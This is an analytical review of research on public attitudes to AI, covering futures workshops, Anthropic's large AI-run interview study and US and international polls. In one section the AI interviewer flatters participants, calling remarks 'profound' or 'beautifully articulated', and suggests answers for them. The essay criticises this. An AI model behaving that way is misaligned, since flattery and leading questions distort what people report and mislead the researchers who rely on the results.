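World-building workshops are quicker. Participants invent a future society and work out what living there would be like. Hermann (2026), in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias*, describes a workshop run by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research group, where she was one of three science fiction experts. The organisers assigned each group of five a utopian, dystopian or ambivalent future to create, set ten years ahead. Hermann's group, which had the utopia, listed uses of AI they would like to see, including fairer health care and help for teachers, and then imagined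 a typical day for a teenager called Kai. One man said afterwards that he had never thought so positively about the future.

Hermann had seen earlier workshops produce clichés about flying cars and household robots, much like the students' good futures. Imagining Kai may have helped this group avoid such clichés, because it is hard to describe somebody's day without deciding who teaches them and how they spend their time. The evidence is thin, however. Hermann was judging a group she had led herself, after one hour of scenario-building, and she had been determined from the start to make the utopia work. Participants also began with a list of AI applications they wanted, which made it awkward to propose a good future with less AI. It is also unclear whether AI has transformed Kai's world, since it stays mostly in the background.

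Other organisers have tried to limit their own influence or that of experts. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop where people from varied backgrounds imagined desirable futures ten years ahead. The organisers deliberately did not seek agreement, since doing so can silence minorities. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) reports on workshops where students, priests, retirees and others imagined AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for people. Officials, industry experts and others assessed the ideas only at a later workshop, so they could not discourage participants who were still developing them. In both cases, though, the organisers had already chosen the topic.

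*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of 59 studies, found that 20 used workshops to create their scenarios. In some of the reviewed studies, people without expertise wrote the scenarios themselves, while in others researchers wrote them after watching or listening to participants. Only scenarios written by participants can safely be treated as their own account of a future.

Researchers can describe a future so that everyone considers the same one. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2025) used 2,401 responses from the 2021 and 2023 waves of a US survey. Respondents imagined a world with widespread *sentient* AI, meaning AI that can feel things such as pleasure and pain. They then made six forecasts, including whether people would exploit AI labour, treat AI cruelly or campaign for its rights. Their expectations were mixed on average, and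 varied with their politics and with how readily they saw minds or human qualities in machines.

This method avoids the problem of the Budapest interviews, where the good and bad futures involved very different amounts of change. But we can't tell whether respondents would have thought of such a world on their own, and predicting cruelty is not the same as hoping for it or fearing it. The questions also focus on how people might treat machines rather than on what machines might do to us. Pauketat and colleagues accept that surveys like theirs may lead the public to imagine such futures. A similar survey on transformative AI would need a different scenario, perhaps one in which machines do most jobs.

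Designers can also make objects from an imagined future for people to look at and use. Kornet's exhibition of objects based on activists' scenarios became the model for the Ethnographic Experiential Futures cycle. Researchers first record how people imagine the future, and may add alternatives of their own. They then turn some of these ideas into objects, performances or other experiences, present them to an audience and record the reactions, which can start another round. Even when the ideas come from other people, as in Kornet's exhibition, the designer always has to invent details that nobody mentioned, such as the wording on a sign.

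Salovaara and Vahvelainen (2025), in *Triangulating on Possible Futures*, began with their own ideas instead. They built software for two imaginary companies, set five to ten years ahead, and recruited 13 people with some background in business or economics. Each person spent a pretend morning at one company and a pretend afternoon at the other, judging how news articles would affect share prices. A fake AI gave them advice that the researchers had prepared in advance. Invezterr's software helped workers improve their skills, while Stockify's used their corrections to train an AI that might eventually replace them.

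Participants rated their attitude to using Invezterr's software at 5.52 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for Stockify's. Nine felt they had a high level of control at Invezterr, and only four did at Stockify. But they had been told beforehand that Invezterr saw its workers as "a valuable asset" and that Stockify needed them only until its AI stopped making mistakes, so their preference for Invezterr partly reflects that introduction. Some participants' positive comments about Stockify are more informative, because the introduction gave no reason to expect them. Stockify's software awarded points for correcting the AI, and a few participants enjoyed this or were pleased that their corrections could improve the system for other people. One said she may have put more effort into her work there.

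## Anthropic's 80,508 interviews conducted by an AI

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. In one week, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 and said it believed this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted, since the biggest earlier ones it could find had about 60,000 participants each. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible. The interviewer told people to allow 10 to 15 minutes, whereas the 60 interviews in the Budapest study, conducted by people, each took half an hour or more, and Textor's shortest took an hour.

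### What the interviewer asked

Two participants have published their transcripts. One, who works at a startup and builds apps, titled theirs *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The other, a visual-effects artist, titled theirs *Interview with Claude* (2025). The main questions are almost identical in both, which shows that Anthropic had fixed them in advance.

The interviewer began by asking people what they had last used a chatbot for. It then asked the magic wand question and why the wish mattered to them. Next it asked for a time when AI had taken a step toward that vision, and whether AI might be developed in ways "that would be contrary to your vision or what you value". It ended by asking if they had anything else to say. The follow-up questions in between depended on their answers.

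Anthropic reports the main question as "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" But in both transcripts, the interviewer asked what people would choose if AI could help them with "anything in your life", a wording even more likely to draw personal answers.

The follow-up questions pushed people further in the same direction. Many first said they wanted to be more productive, then talked about seeing more of their families when the interviewer asked what that would make possible. Anthropic treats the later answer as the underlying hope. It may be, but most people asked why they want less paperwork will eventually mention family, health or peace of mind.

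Some of the probing was good. When the artist described, without mentioning AI, how they had started a video render on a work computer from a plane, the interviewer asked what part AI had played. The artist had forgotten to say that Claude found the right file, a detail that a survey with a blank text box would have missed. At other times the interviewer supplied the answer. When the artist wished for reminders, an up-to-date calendar and automatic grocery orders, the interviewer suggested that the deeper goal was to free up "mental bandwidth" and asked if that sounded right, and the artist said yeah. The interviewer also praised people constantly, calling one remark "a profound insight" and another "beautifully articulated". Textor wanted interviewers to probe without steering, and most of them would not have been allowed to do this.

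Both participants brought up human-level or superhuman AI without prompting, and both doubted that it was coming. The app builder thought language models were the wrong route to it. The artist thought companies would stop developing AI further once it could replace half of all jobs, because going beyond that wouldn't be profitable. The interviewer didn't ask either of them what they would want if they were wrong. Two transcripts can't show how often this happened, but none of the fixed questions described a transformed society, so people who talked about one brought it up themselves.

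### How Claude turned conversations into percentages

Researchers first removed identifying details. Programs built on Claude then categorized each conversation by, among other things, the person's main hope, concerns, occupation (if mentioned), and general attitude to AI. Claude also picked out representative quotes, which staff checked by hand.

Each person could have only one main hope, so the shares for the nine hopes add up to about 99%. The remaining 1% of people described no vision. A woman who wants AI to do her accounts and to cure her daughter's illness counts toward only one of those categories. This rule lowers the figure for any hope that many people hold but few put first.

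Concerns had no such limit. People voiced 2.3 on average, and the shares for the 13 main concerns add up to about 194%. The percentages for hopes and concerns therefore can't be compared directly, which is also true of the Public Record's lists.

The share of people who raised unreliability also depended on which part of the interview Anthropic counted. In answers to the question about unwanted development, 26.7% worried about it, making it the most common concern. When Anthropic counted complaints about it anywhere in the interview, the figure rose to 37%.

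Claude rated the attitude to AI in each transcript from 1 to 7, and Anthropic counted scores of 5 and above as positive, which came to 67% worldwide. The interviewer didn't ask people for an overall verdict, so the score reflects how they talked in a conversation whose first half was about wishes and successes. The cut-off also treats lukewarm people who scored 5 the same as enthusiasts who scored 7, and groups neutral people who scored 4 with those who dislike AI. In its comparison of regions, Anthropic labels the remaining 33% "negative", although they seem to include the neutral people.

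### What people hoped for and worried about

| Main hope | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | Handing over routine tasks to do better work | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation | Growth, wellbeing, coaching, companionship | 13.7% |
| Life management | Schedules, organisation, less mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom | More time for family, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
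| Financial independence | Income and economic security | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation | Progress on disease, poverty, climate or inequality | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | Starting and growing a business | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | Knowledge, skills, personal tuition | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | Making art, games, music, films or books | 5.6% |

These are mostly hopes for improvements to the respondent's present life. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step toward their vision, 81% said yes, which would be surprising if they had hoped for change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The 9.4% who hoped for societal transformation came closest to wanting change that large. They talked most about health care, often because they had lost a relative or were ill themselves.

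Almost everyone Anthropic interviewed could describe something good, whereas the Budapest students found good futures hard to imagine. The most likely reason is that the students had to picture the world in 50 to 100 years, while Claude's users could talk about the near future. The contrast fits Textor's view that people anticipate their own futures better than their society's. Even so, Anthropic noticed something like the imagination gap. Concerns were more varied and concrete than hopes, which seemed to come down to a few basic desires. Some of that variety may come from the coding, which allowed several concerns per person but only one hope.

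After unreliability, the most common concerns were jobs and the economy (22.3%), loss of human autonomy (21.9%) and *cognitive atrophy*, the fear that people who rely on AI will lose the ability to think for themselves (16.3%). About 11% had no concerns. While 11.7% said AI was too restricted, 10.8% said it was too agreeable. Existential risk, which covered uncontrollable and superintelligent AI as well as extinction, was the least common of the 13 concerns at 6.7%. Interviewees had to raise it themselves when asked what would go against their own vision and values, and the figures are much higher in polls that name the danger.

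Worry about jobs and the economy predicted a person's attitude to AI better than any other concern. This worry was lower in most poorer regions, and attitudes there were more positive. In sub-Saharan Africa, 24% of interviewees were not classed as positive about AI, compared with 36% in Western Europe. Many African interviewees saw AI as a way to start a business without investors. People in East Asia worried less than those elsewhere about governance and surveillance, and more about cognitive atrophy and loss of meaning.

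### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic's main conclusion is that people don't divide into optimists and pessimists. It paired five benefits with five related harms and counted how many people discussed each one anywhere in the interview. It also recorded whether people had seen the benefit or harm firsthand or only expected it.

| Benefit | Raised it | Had seen it | Related harm | Raised it | Had seen it |
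|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Cognitive atrophy | 17% | 8% |
| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliability | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Illusory productivity | 18% | 17% |
| Economic empowerment | 28% | 19% | Economic displacement | 18% | 4% |

Most people who mentioned a benefit of AI had experienced it. Most of those who complained that AI was unreliable, or that its time savings were illusory, had experienced this too, but most of those who worried about losing work to AI had not yet seen it happen.

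To find out whether the same people raised both halves of a pair, Anthropic compared the share who did with the share expected if the two were unrelated. For example, 16% of interviewees raised emotional support and 12% raised emotional dependence, so about 2% (16% of 12%) would have raised both if there were no link. Anthropic says that 22% raised at least one, which means about 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). That is three times the expected share, the highest of the five ratios. The lowest was 1.6, for the economic pair, where about 8% raised both and 5% would be expected by chance.

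In both pairs, people who raised the benefit also raised the matching harm more often than chance would predict, but most of them did not mention that harm. Despite the ratio of three, fewer than four in ten people who valued emotional support (6 out of every 16) also feared dependence. Among those who raised economic empowerment, fewer than three in ten also raised displacement. Nearly everyone had some hope and about nine in ten had some concern, but the interviewer had asked everybody for both.

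Anthropic acknowledges that two features of the study could have led people to dwell on tensions and on the positive. The interviewees were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about hopes first and then about concerns that would run counter to those hopes. But Anthropic argues that if the structure of the interview had caused the pattern, the ratios should be roughly the same for every pair and every group of people, and they are not.

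This reply is weaker than it looks, partly because the ratios have different possible maximums. Half of all interviewees mentioned saving time, so the ratio for that pair could not have exceeded 2, even if everyone who complained of illusory productivity had also mentioned saving time. For emotional support the maximum is about 6. The ratios would therefore probably differ even if the interview had influenced every topic equally. This doesn't explain why the economic pair had the lowest ratio, though, because that ratio could have reached 3.6.

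The wording of the question may explain that. Someone who has just wished for emotional support can easily think of dependence when asked what would go against that wish. Someone who has wished for a successful business might think of high prices or powerful competitors before the loss of a job they no longer have. The question would then produce more matching fears for some hopes than for others, and this is the uneven pattern that Anthropic says rules out the question as the cause. The interviewer sometimes suggested the tension itself. It asked the visual-effects artist how they reconciled their hopes with the harms they had described, and the artist answered that they didn't try to.

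Anthropic's other argument is better. People who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming too dependent on it than about losing it. Both would go against their vision, so the question alone doesn't explain why they worried more about dependence. With 80,508 interviews, Anthropic had enough participants to have Claude ask a random half about concerns first, which would have settled much of this.

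### AI and human interviewers compared

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 university students in Denmark to a text-chat interview with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person. The students discussed asking for help with their studies. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide and chat window, and the students knew which kind they had.

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
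|---|---|---|
| Median length of interview | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total text from the student (characters) | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Average answer (characters) | 112 | 150 |
| Time taken to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The AI got more text out of people mainly because it typed faster and could ask more questions. Individual answers to the AI were shorter, though the difference was not statistically significant. The difference in specificity was not significant either, but with so few students, human interviewers could still have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points. Guven and colleagues excluded all four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages. They fixed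 the system before continuing, so the table shows its performance without those faults.

The comparison put both the AI and the human interviewers at a disadvantage. The AI was a small, freely available model far weaker than Claude, and the human interviewers could not use their voices or faces to put students at ease. Guven and colleagues expect human interviewers to do considerably better in person. In *MimiTalk* (2025), an even smaller comparison with 10 participants, the human-led interviews brought out differences between academic disciplines, while the AI-led ones produced a more structured set of themes. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to who was in which group.

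The skipped questions are the clearest evidence against the AI interviewer. Students may have felt less rude refusing a machine, or grown tired of its follow-ups. They were also on campus and would get a free lunch afterward, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many people would quit an AI interview at home.

It didn't measure candour either. Because people can easily refuse a machine, they might also find it easier to tell it the truth, and many of Anthropic's interviewees were strikingly open. One student described their conversations with Claude as something like an emotional affair. The interviewer had asked people not to share health details, but the artist talked about having ADHD and the app builder about a mental health crisis that a chatbot had made worse. The app builder mentioned the crisis only when asked if they had anything else to add, which is a good reason to end with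 an open question.

People also have reasons to hold back. Anthropic says it may use the December answers to improve its models, and it also collects account data for interviews after 23 March 2026. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) criticised the release of transcripts from the earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, on the grounds that removing names did not reliably protect the scientists among them.

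### Errors in automatic coding

People don't always agree on how to code interviews. In the Danish experiment, two human coders gave the same specificity score to only 53% of answers, though their scores were within one point of each other on 94%. A program applies the same instructions to every transcript, but if it misclassifies a certain kind of remark, it may repeat that error across the 80,508 interviews.

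Classification errors matter most for rare categories. If a program found 80% of the people who raised existential risk and wrongly added 3% of everyone else, it would report the published 6.7% when the true share was only 4.8%. If it still found 80% but added nobody by mistake, the true share would be 8.4%. These error rates are invented, but a large sample does not correct real ones. With 80,508 interviews, chance variation in who took part amounts to only about 0.2 percentage points, so small differences between categories look more certain than they are.

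### A company's model asking the company's users

Claude conducted the interviews, sorted the answers, rated the attitudes and helped choose the quotes. If it tends to interpret "I want to be less busy" as a wish for AI assistance, that tendency could affect every stage, and no later stage would correct it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by having another company's model, or outside researchers, code a sample of the transcripts.

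ThePrint listed as one of the study's limitations that Anthropic's own product was asking people about Anthropic's field. People may be polite about AI when an AI interviews them, but the artist accused Anthropic's staff of hubris and asked whether a single mother doing data entry counted as redundant. Claude agreed that this was exactly the kind of perspective the research needed. An interviewer that endorses whatever it hears can turn a passing thought into a firm opinion, even though it may not bias answers toward AI in particular.

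Anthropic also chose what to ask and what to publish. It removed the names of other companies' AI products, so readers can see some of the praise and blame for Claude but can't compare it with what people said about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that analyses by AI labs often answer the lab's own questions rather than those outside researchers would ask. It let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude usage data. A similar arrangement for the interviews would let outside researchers decide whether to ask about transformative AI.

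### Follow-up studies in 2026

In April, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to compare fears about jobs with the share of each occupation's work that people were already giving to Claude. The proportion of people who saw their own job as under threat rose by 1.3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in that share. People whose work AI had sped up most were among the most worried, but so were those it had slowed down, including artists who found it useless for their own work but feared it would take their market.

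The interviewer hadn't asked about most of this. Claude inferred occupations from passing remarks and could work out career stage for only about half of the interviewees. Anthropic warns that these inferences could be wrong and that its measures depend on what people happened to mention, so the findings need checking against surveys that ask directly. Also in April, Anthropic (2026) launched a survey on AI and work that includes a question about what people would ideally want from AI.

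A separate Anthropic study, *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December, followed people over time. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, and *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 624 of them again in September. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Claude rated 80% of the people it interviewed as positive about AI, 15% as neutral and about 6% as negative. If the study of 80,508 interviews had a similar balance, most of the 33% it labelled negative were probably neutral.

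The new study gives some support to the fear of cognitive atrophy, which about half of those who raised it in the interviews had not yet seen come true. Of the four aspects of wellbeing the study tracked, only people's sense of their own capability fell significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12. Among those aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, and a quarter of them reported losing skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Everyone in the study used Claude and fewer than a third came back in September, so the drop may have causes other than AI.

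## What large surveys find about hopes and fears

Everyone Anthropic interviewed already used Claude. To learn what a whole country thinks, pollsters also have to reach people who have never used a chatbot, and ask questions that anyone can answer in a few seconds. National polls in the United States consistently find that worry about AI is more common than enthusiasm, but their estimates of how common each is vary considerably. Few of these polls describe a transformed society to respondents.

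### How AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI

The AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 is a good example of a careful national survey. NORC picks households at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households and invites them by post, email, telephone or in person to join its AmeriSpeak panel. It then draws panel members at random for each poll. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a July poll of the same panel, in which members could answer in English or Spanish and received a small payment. Of the 1,165 who took part, 1,112 answered online and the rest by telephone. NORC removed 83 interviews because the person had skipped at least half of the questions, rushed, or given identical answers throughout the question grids.

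About 25% of the households NORC selected joined its panel, and about 30% of the panel members invited in July completed the survey, so the overall response rate was 7.4%. The people who took part may differ from those who did not.

*Weighting* corrects part of this. NORC compares its respondents with the population by age, gender, region, race, education and 2024 vote, then counts people from under-represented groups more heavily. For example, if adults under 30 made up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, each of them would count about double. If half of them said AI was moving too fast, compared with 70% of everyone else, weighting would lower the overall figure from 68% to 66%.

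The AI poll of 2,140 adults had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. If NORC repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 2.9 points of the figure it would get by asking everyone the same question. A simple random sample of 2,140 would have a margin of about 2.1 points. The poll's margin is larger mainly because some respondents' answers count more than others', so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,140. Margins are wider for smaller groups. In July, the margin was 3.7 points for all adults and 6.0 for Republicans.

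The questionnaire needs as much care as the sample, since many respondents have barely thought about AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that Pew avoids technical terms such as "algorithmic bias". Pew often includes "not sure" as an answer, and about a fifth of people choose it on some questions.

In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too fast, a gap too large to be due to chance.

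Other pollsters got similar results. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about right" and 2% for "too slowly", with 16% not sure. Pew's "not sure" option may have drawn people mainly from the other two answers, since its figure for "too quickly" is almost identical to AP-NORC's. YouGov (2026) found 71% for "too fast" in early May. But these answers don't show what people think AI is moving too fast for. One person may be thinking of schools that can't keep up with cheating, and another of human extinction.

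### Five overall verdicts on AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys that asked for an overall view of AI. Roser considers opt-in polls too prone to bias, so the comparison includes only surveys with probability samples. Quinnipiac phoned randomly generated numbers, and the other four pollsters used randomly recruited panels.

Pew asked people how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, whereas the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports what people expected AI to do to the country over the next decade.

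| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Adults | Question, in brief | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both? | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | May | 3,270 | Does AI do more harm or more good? | Nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac | March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 55% | 34% |
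| Annenberg | June–July | 1,320 | Will AI affect the United States positively or negatively over the next decade? | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and The Washington Post | October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | More than half | Fewer than half |

More people gave a negative answer than a positive one in every survey, but the ratio was almost six to one in Pew's and only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Much of the difference probably comes from the middle answer. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good. The negative shares are almost the same, but the positive share is 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll. Many people who would take a middle answer may therefore lean towards the benefits when they have to choose, although the two questions also differ in other ways. Taken alone,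 Pew's 9% positive share greatly understates how many Americans see some good in AI.

Two Ipsos polls show a similar contrast. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's current impact on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive. In Ipsos' poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, a majority called AI bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). In that poll, 17% said "extremely bad" and 2% said "extremely good".

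Opinion has also changed unevenly. According to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup (2026), by contrast, describes attitudes that improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Semafor reports that the share who saw more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Concern and judgements about harm need not move together, since someone who was already worried in 2023 may have decided only this year that the harm outweighs the good.

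The gap between the parties depends on the question too. In Pew's survey it was seven points, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. On AP-NORC's question about pace, it was 22 points. Pace had become a political issue by then, because President Trump had publicly opposed slowing down.

### Fear for human survival

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The university funds its own polls, according to a July release from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

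"Could potentially" is a low bar, and surveys that set a higher one report lower figures. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% said it was *likely* that AI would drive humanity extinct. Jain's survey ended in early June, before the warnings from AI company leaders in September, so some of the difference may be because people changed their minds.

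Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and a quarter of the sample thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. The title says these people don't care, but they may, since they could name only two issues. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and that no politician can prevent it, could sensibly name the cost of living and health care. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without much thought, which would make the 27% a poor measure of what people expect.

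Americans seem to worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans also worried about AI models harming people on their own.

Concern about extinction has grown mainly on the left. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Conservatives' concern should have risen too if the danger had become more obvious to everyone. Liberals may have paid more attention to the warnings, or become more worried because a president they distrust opposed slowing AI down.

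### Superintelligence, lost jobs and a pause

The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports a CNN poll by the research firm SSRS in which nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about the possibility of AI eventually surpassing human intelligence. Three-quarters of the same sample said AI's rapid growth made them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. Because the same people answered both questions, different samples can't explain the gap. It suggests that attitudes to present-day AI understate how worried people would be about far more capable AI, though the two questions were also worded slightly differently.

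CNN did not tell respondents who would control such an AI, what it would be used for or what would happen to their income. One person may have pictured a scientific adviser that anyone could consult, while another may have pictured *The Terminator*. Their answers show that the idea alarms people, but not which version they might accept.

Questions about jobs are even further from transformative AI. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 65% of respondents said AI would decrease the number of jobs in the United States, 18% said it would increase the number and 17% expected no effect. The share expecting fewer jobs was 70% in the March release of the Quinnipiac University Poll and nearly 80% in Gallup's survey, which asked about the next decade. A decrease could mean losing 1% of jobs or 90%. Most of these respondents were probably imagining something well short of mass automation, since very few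 US workers in the survey by Anthropic's researchers expected AI to be able to handle most of their work by 2030. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, described the end of one occupation rather than an economy that no longer needs workers when he told Ortutay and Sanders that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down his interstate day and night.

Pollsters have come closer to a concrete proposal when asking about a pause. Quinnipiac, for example, offered the option of stopping AI development until its safety can be evaluated, but fewer people chose this than slowing down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more informative than most because it includes a trade-off. It found that 86% supported making companies meet independent standards even if this slowed development, while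 9% were opposed.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters chose careful development of AI to manage the risks, and two in ten chose rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. These were the only two choices, and each combined a speed with a reason. A voter who wanted rapid progress because her son had a rare disease would have had to choose the answer about China.

News organisations and universities paid for most of these polls, and editors tend to want one striking number on a topical subject. That may be why so few of the questions explain a scenario before asking about it. Describing a world where machines did most jobs, and then asking people what they would want there, would take several minutes per respondent.

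### Comparing countries

A 2026 Ipsos survey of people in 32 countries found that those in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Gallup found a similar pattern in a study and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

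Translation is the most obvious problem with such comparisons. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes a poll in which 63% of Americans agreed with the Ipsos statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Translators have to find a word as mild as "nervous" in every language, because fewer people would agree if the word were closer to "afraid". "Excited" is even harder to translate. The French *excité* can mean agitated or aroused, so a translator would probably choose something like "enthusiastic", which is calmer.

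People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, which would raise the figures for both nervousness and excitement. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing the gap between the two figures across countries. This doesn't correct the sampling bias in poorer countries, where online surveys mostly reach educated people in cities.

*What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, cautions against generalising its findings across countries. Still, the broad regional pattern is probably real, because Anthropic's interviewees in most poorer regions were also more positive about AI than those in Western Europe, even though they answered open questions instead of reacting to statements. Small differences, such as a few points between Japan and Germany, are much less reliable.

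### Fears and hopes in people's own words

In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues let people write their own answers. The team, some of whom worked at Nokia Bell Labs, recruited 330 US residents through Prolific, an online service where people sign up for studies. They matched the sample to the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation.

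Participants first described AI as they would to a friend. They rated their fear and their hope from 0 to 10 and wrote down what they feared and hoped for. The website then showed them the views of 100 prominent people in AI, taken from *Time* magazine's 2023 list. Because participants answered first, they could not simply repeat what a famous researcher had said. Moreira and colleagues then grouped similar answers into themes and counted how often each came up.

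| Theme among the public | Count | Theme among the AI figures | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced employment | 144 | Reduced employment | 13 |
| Better social services, especially medicine | 74 | Loss of privacy | 12 |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 | Irresponsible use of AI | 11 |
| Help with repetitive tasks | 65 | More innovation | 10 |
| Misinformation | 55 | Global conflict | 8 |

Lost jobs topped the lists of fears for both the public and the AI figures. The public mentioned lost jobs almost three times as often as AI becoming uncontrollable, which came up 49 times. In their summary, though, Moreira and colleagues stress the public's fear of uncontrollable AI and contrast it with the AI figures' emphasis on regulation. They also suggest that the AI figures talk about regulation to draw attention away from making money, but counting themes in interviews can't establish motives.

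The two lists also come from different kinds of evidence. *Time*'s journalists had tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a chip designer who never mentioned misinformation may not have had the chance. Members of the public were asked directly about their fears and hopes.

On average, the public rated hope 0.8 points higher than fear, on a scale from −10 to 10. The printed formula subtracts hope from fear, which would make 0.8 slightly fearful, but positive scores mean hope in both the text and the chart. This mild optimism conflicts with the five national surveys. The sample may explain part of the difference, since Prolific's members do paid work online. The method may also explain part of it, because a person who rates hope 7 and fear 6 counts as hopeful here but might well tell Pew that the two are equal.

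Moreira and colleagues also showed each participant ten pairs of statements drawn from 20 fears and 20 hopes of the AI figures. Participants imagined the world ten years ahead and chose the statement in each pair that they wished "we spent the money on". The team used these choices to rank all 40 statements, then calculated how far each group of AI figures was from the public's priorities. Each group's score is the average position of the statements it mentioned, from 0 at the top of the ranking to 1 at the bottom, weighted by how often it mentioned each one. If a group mentioned one statement at 0.1 three times and another at 0.7 once, its score would be (3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ÷ 4, or 0.25. Chance would produce a score of 0.5.

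Younger AI figures matched the public most closely and older ones least closely. Academics and people who were not billionaires also matched it comparatively well. Women and people of colour among the AI figures were a poor match for women and people of colour in the public, so a diverse panel of experts may not speak for a diverse population. However, participants could rank only what the AI figures had already said. They were also choosing how to spend money, so their rankings show policy preferences, which can differ from their hopes and fears. Someone may dread losing her job and still see no use in spending money to prevent it.

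Hopes for medicine and science recur across the surveys. They came second on the public's list here, and CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, more people expected AI to do harm than good in daily life and education, but they were divided on health care. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mix of hope and concern in its title.

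### How well the public foresees AI progress

Pollsters have asked people about many expectations that nobody can check yet. YouGov has regularly asked Americans whether robots will *ever* surpass human intelligence (Our World in Data, 2026). That question has no deadline, so a "yes" can never be proved wrong. Gallup's question about jobs covers the next decade, which won't end for years.

Forecasts whose dates have passed are more useful because they can be checked. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

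The public said AI was moving too fast, even though they underestimated its pace. We can't know from a poll taken before the progress whether foreseeing it would have led more people to say "too fast" or convinced some that a technology capable of so much was worth the risk.

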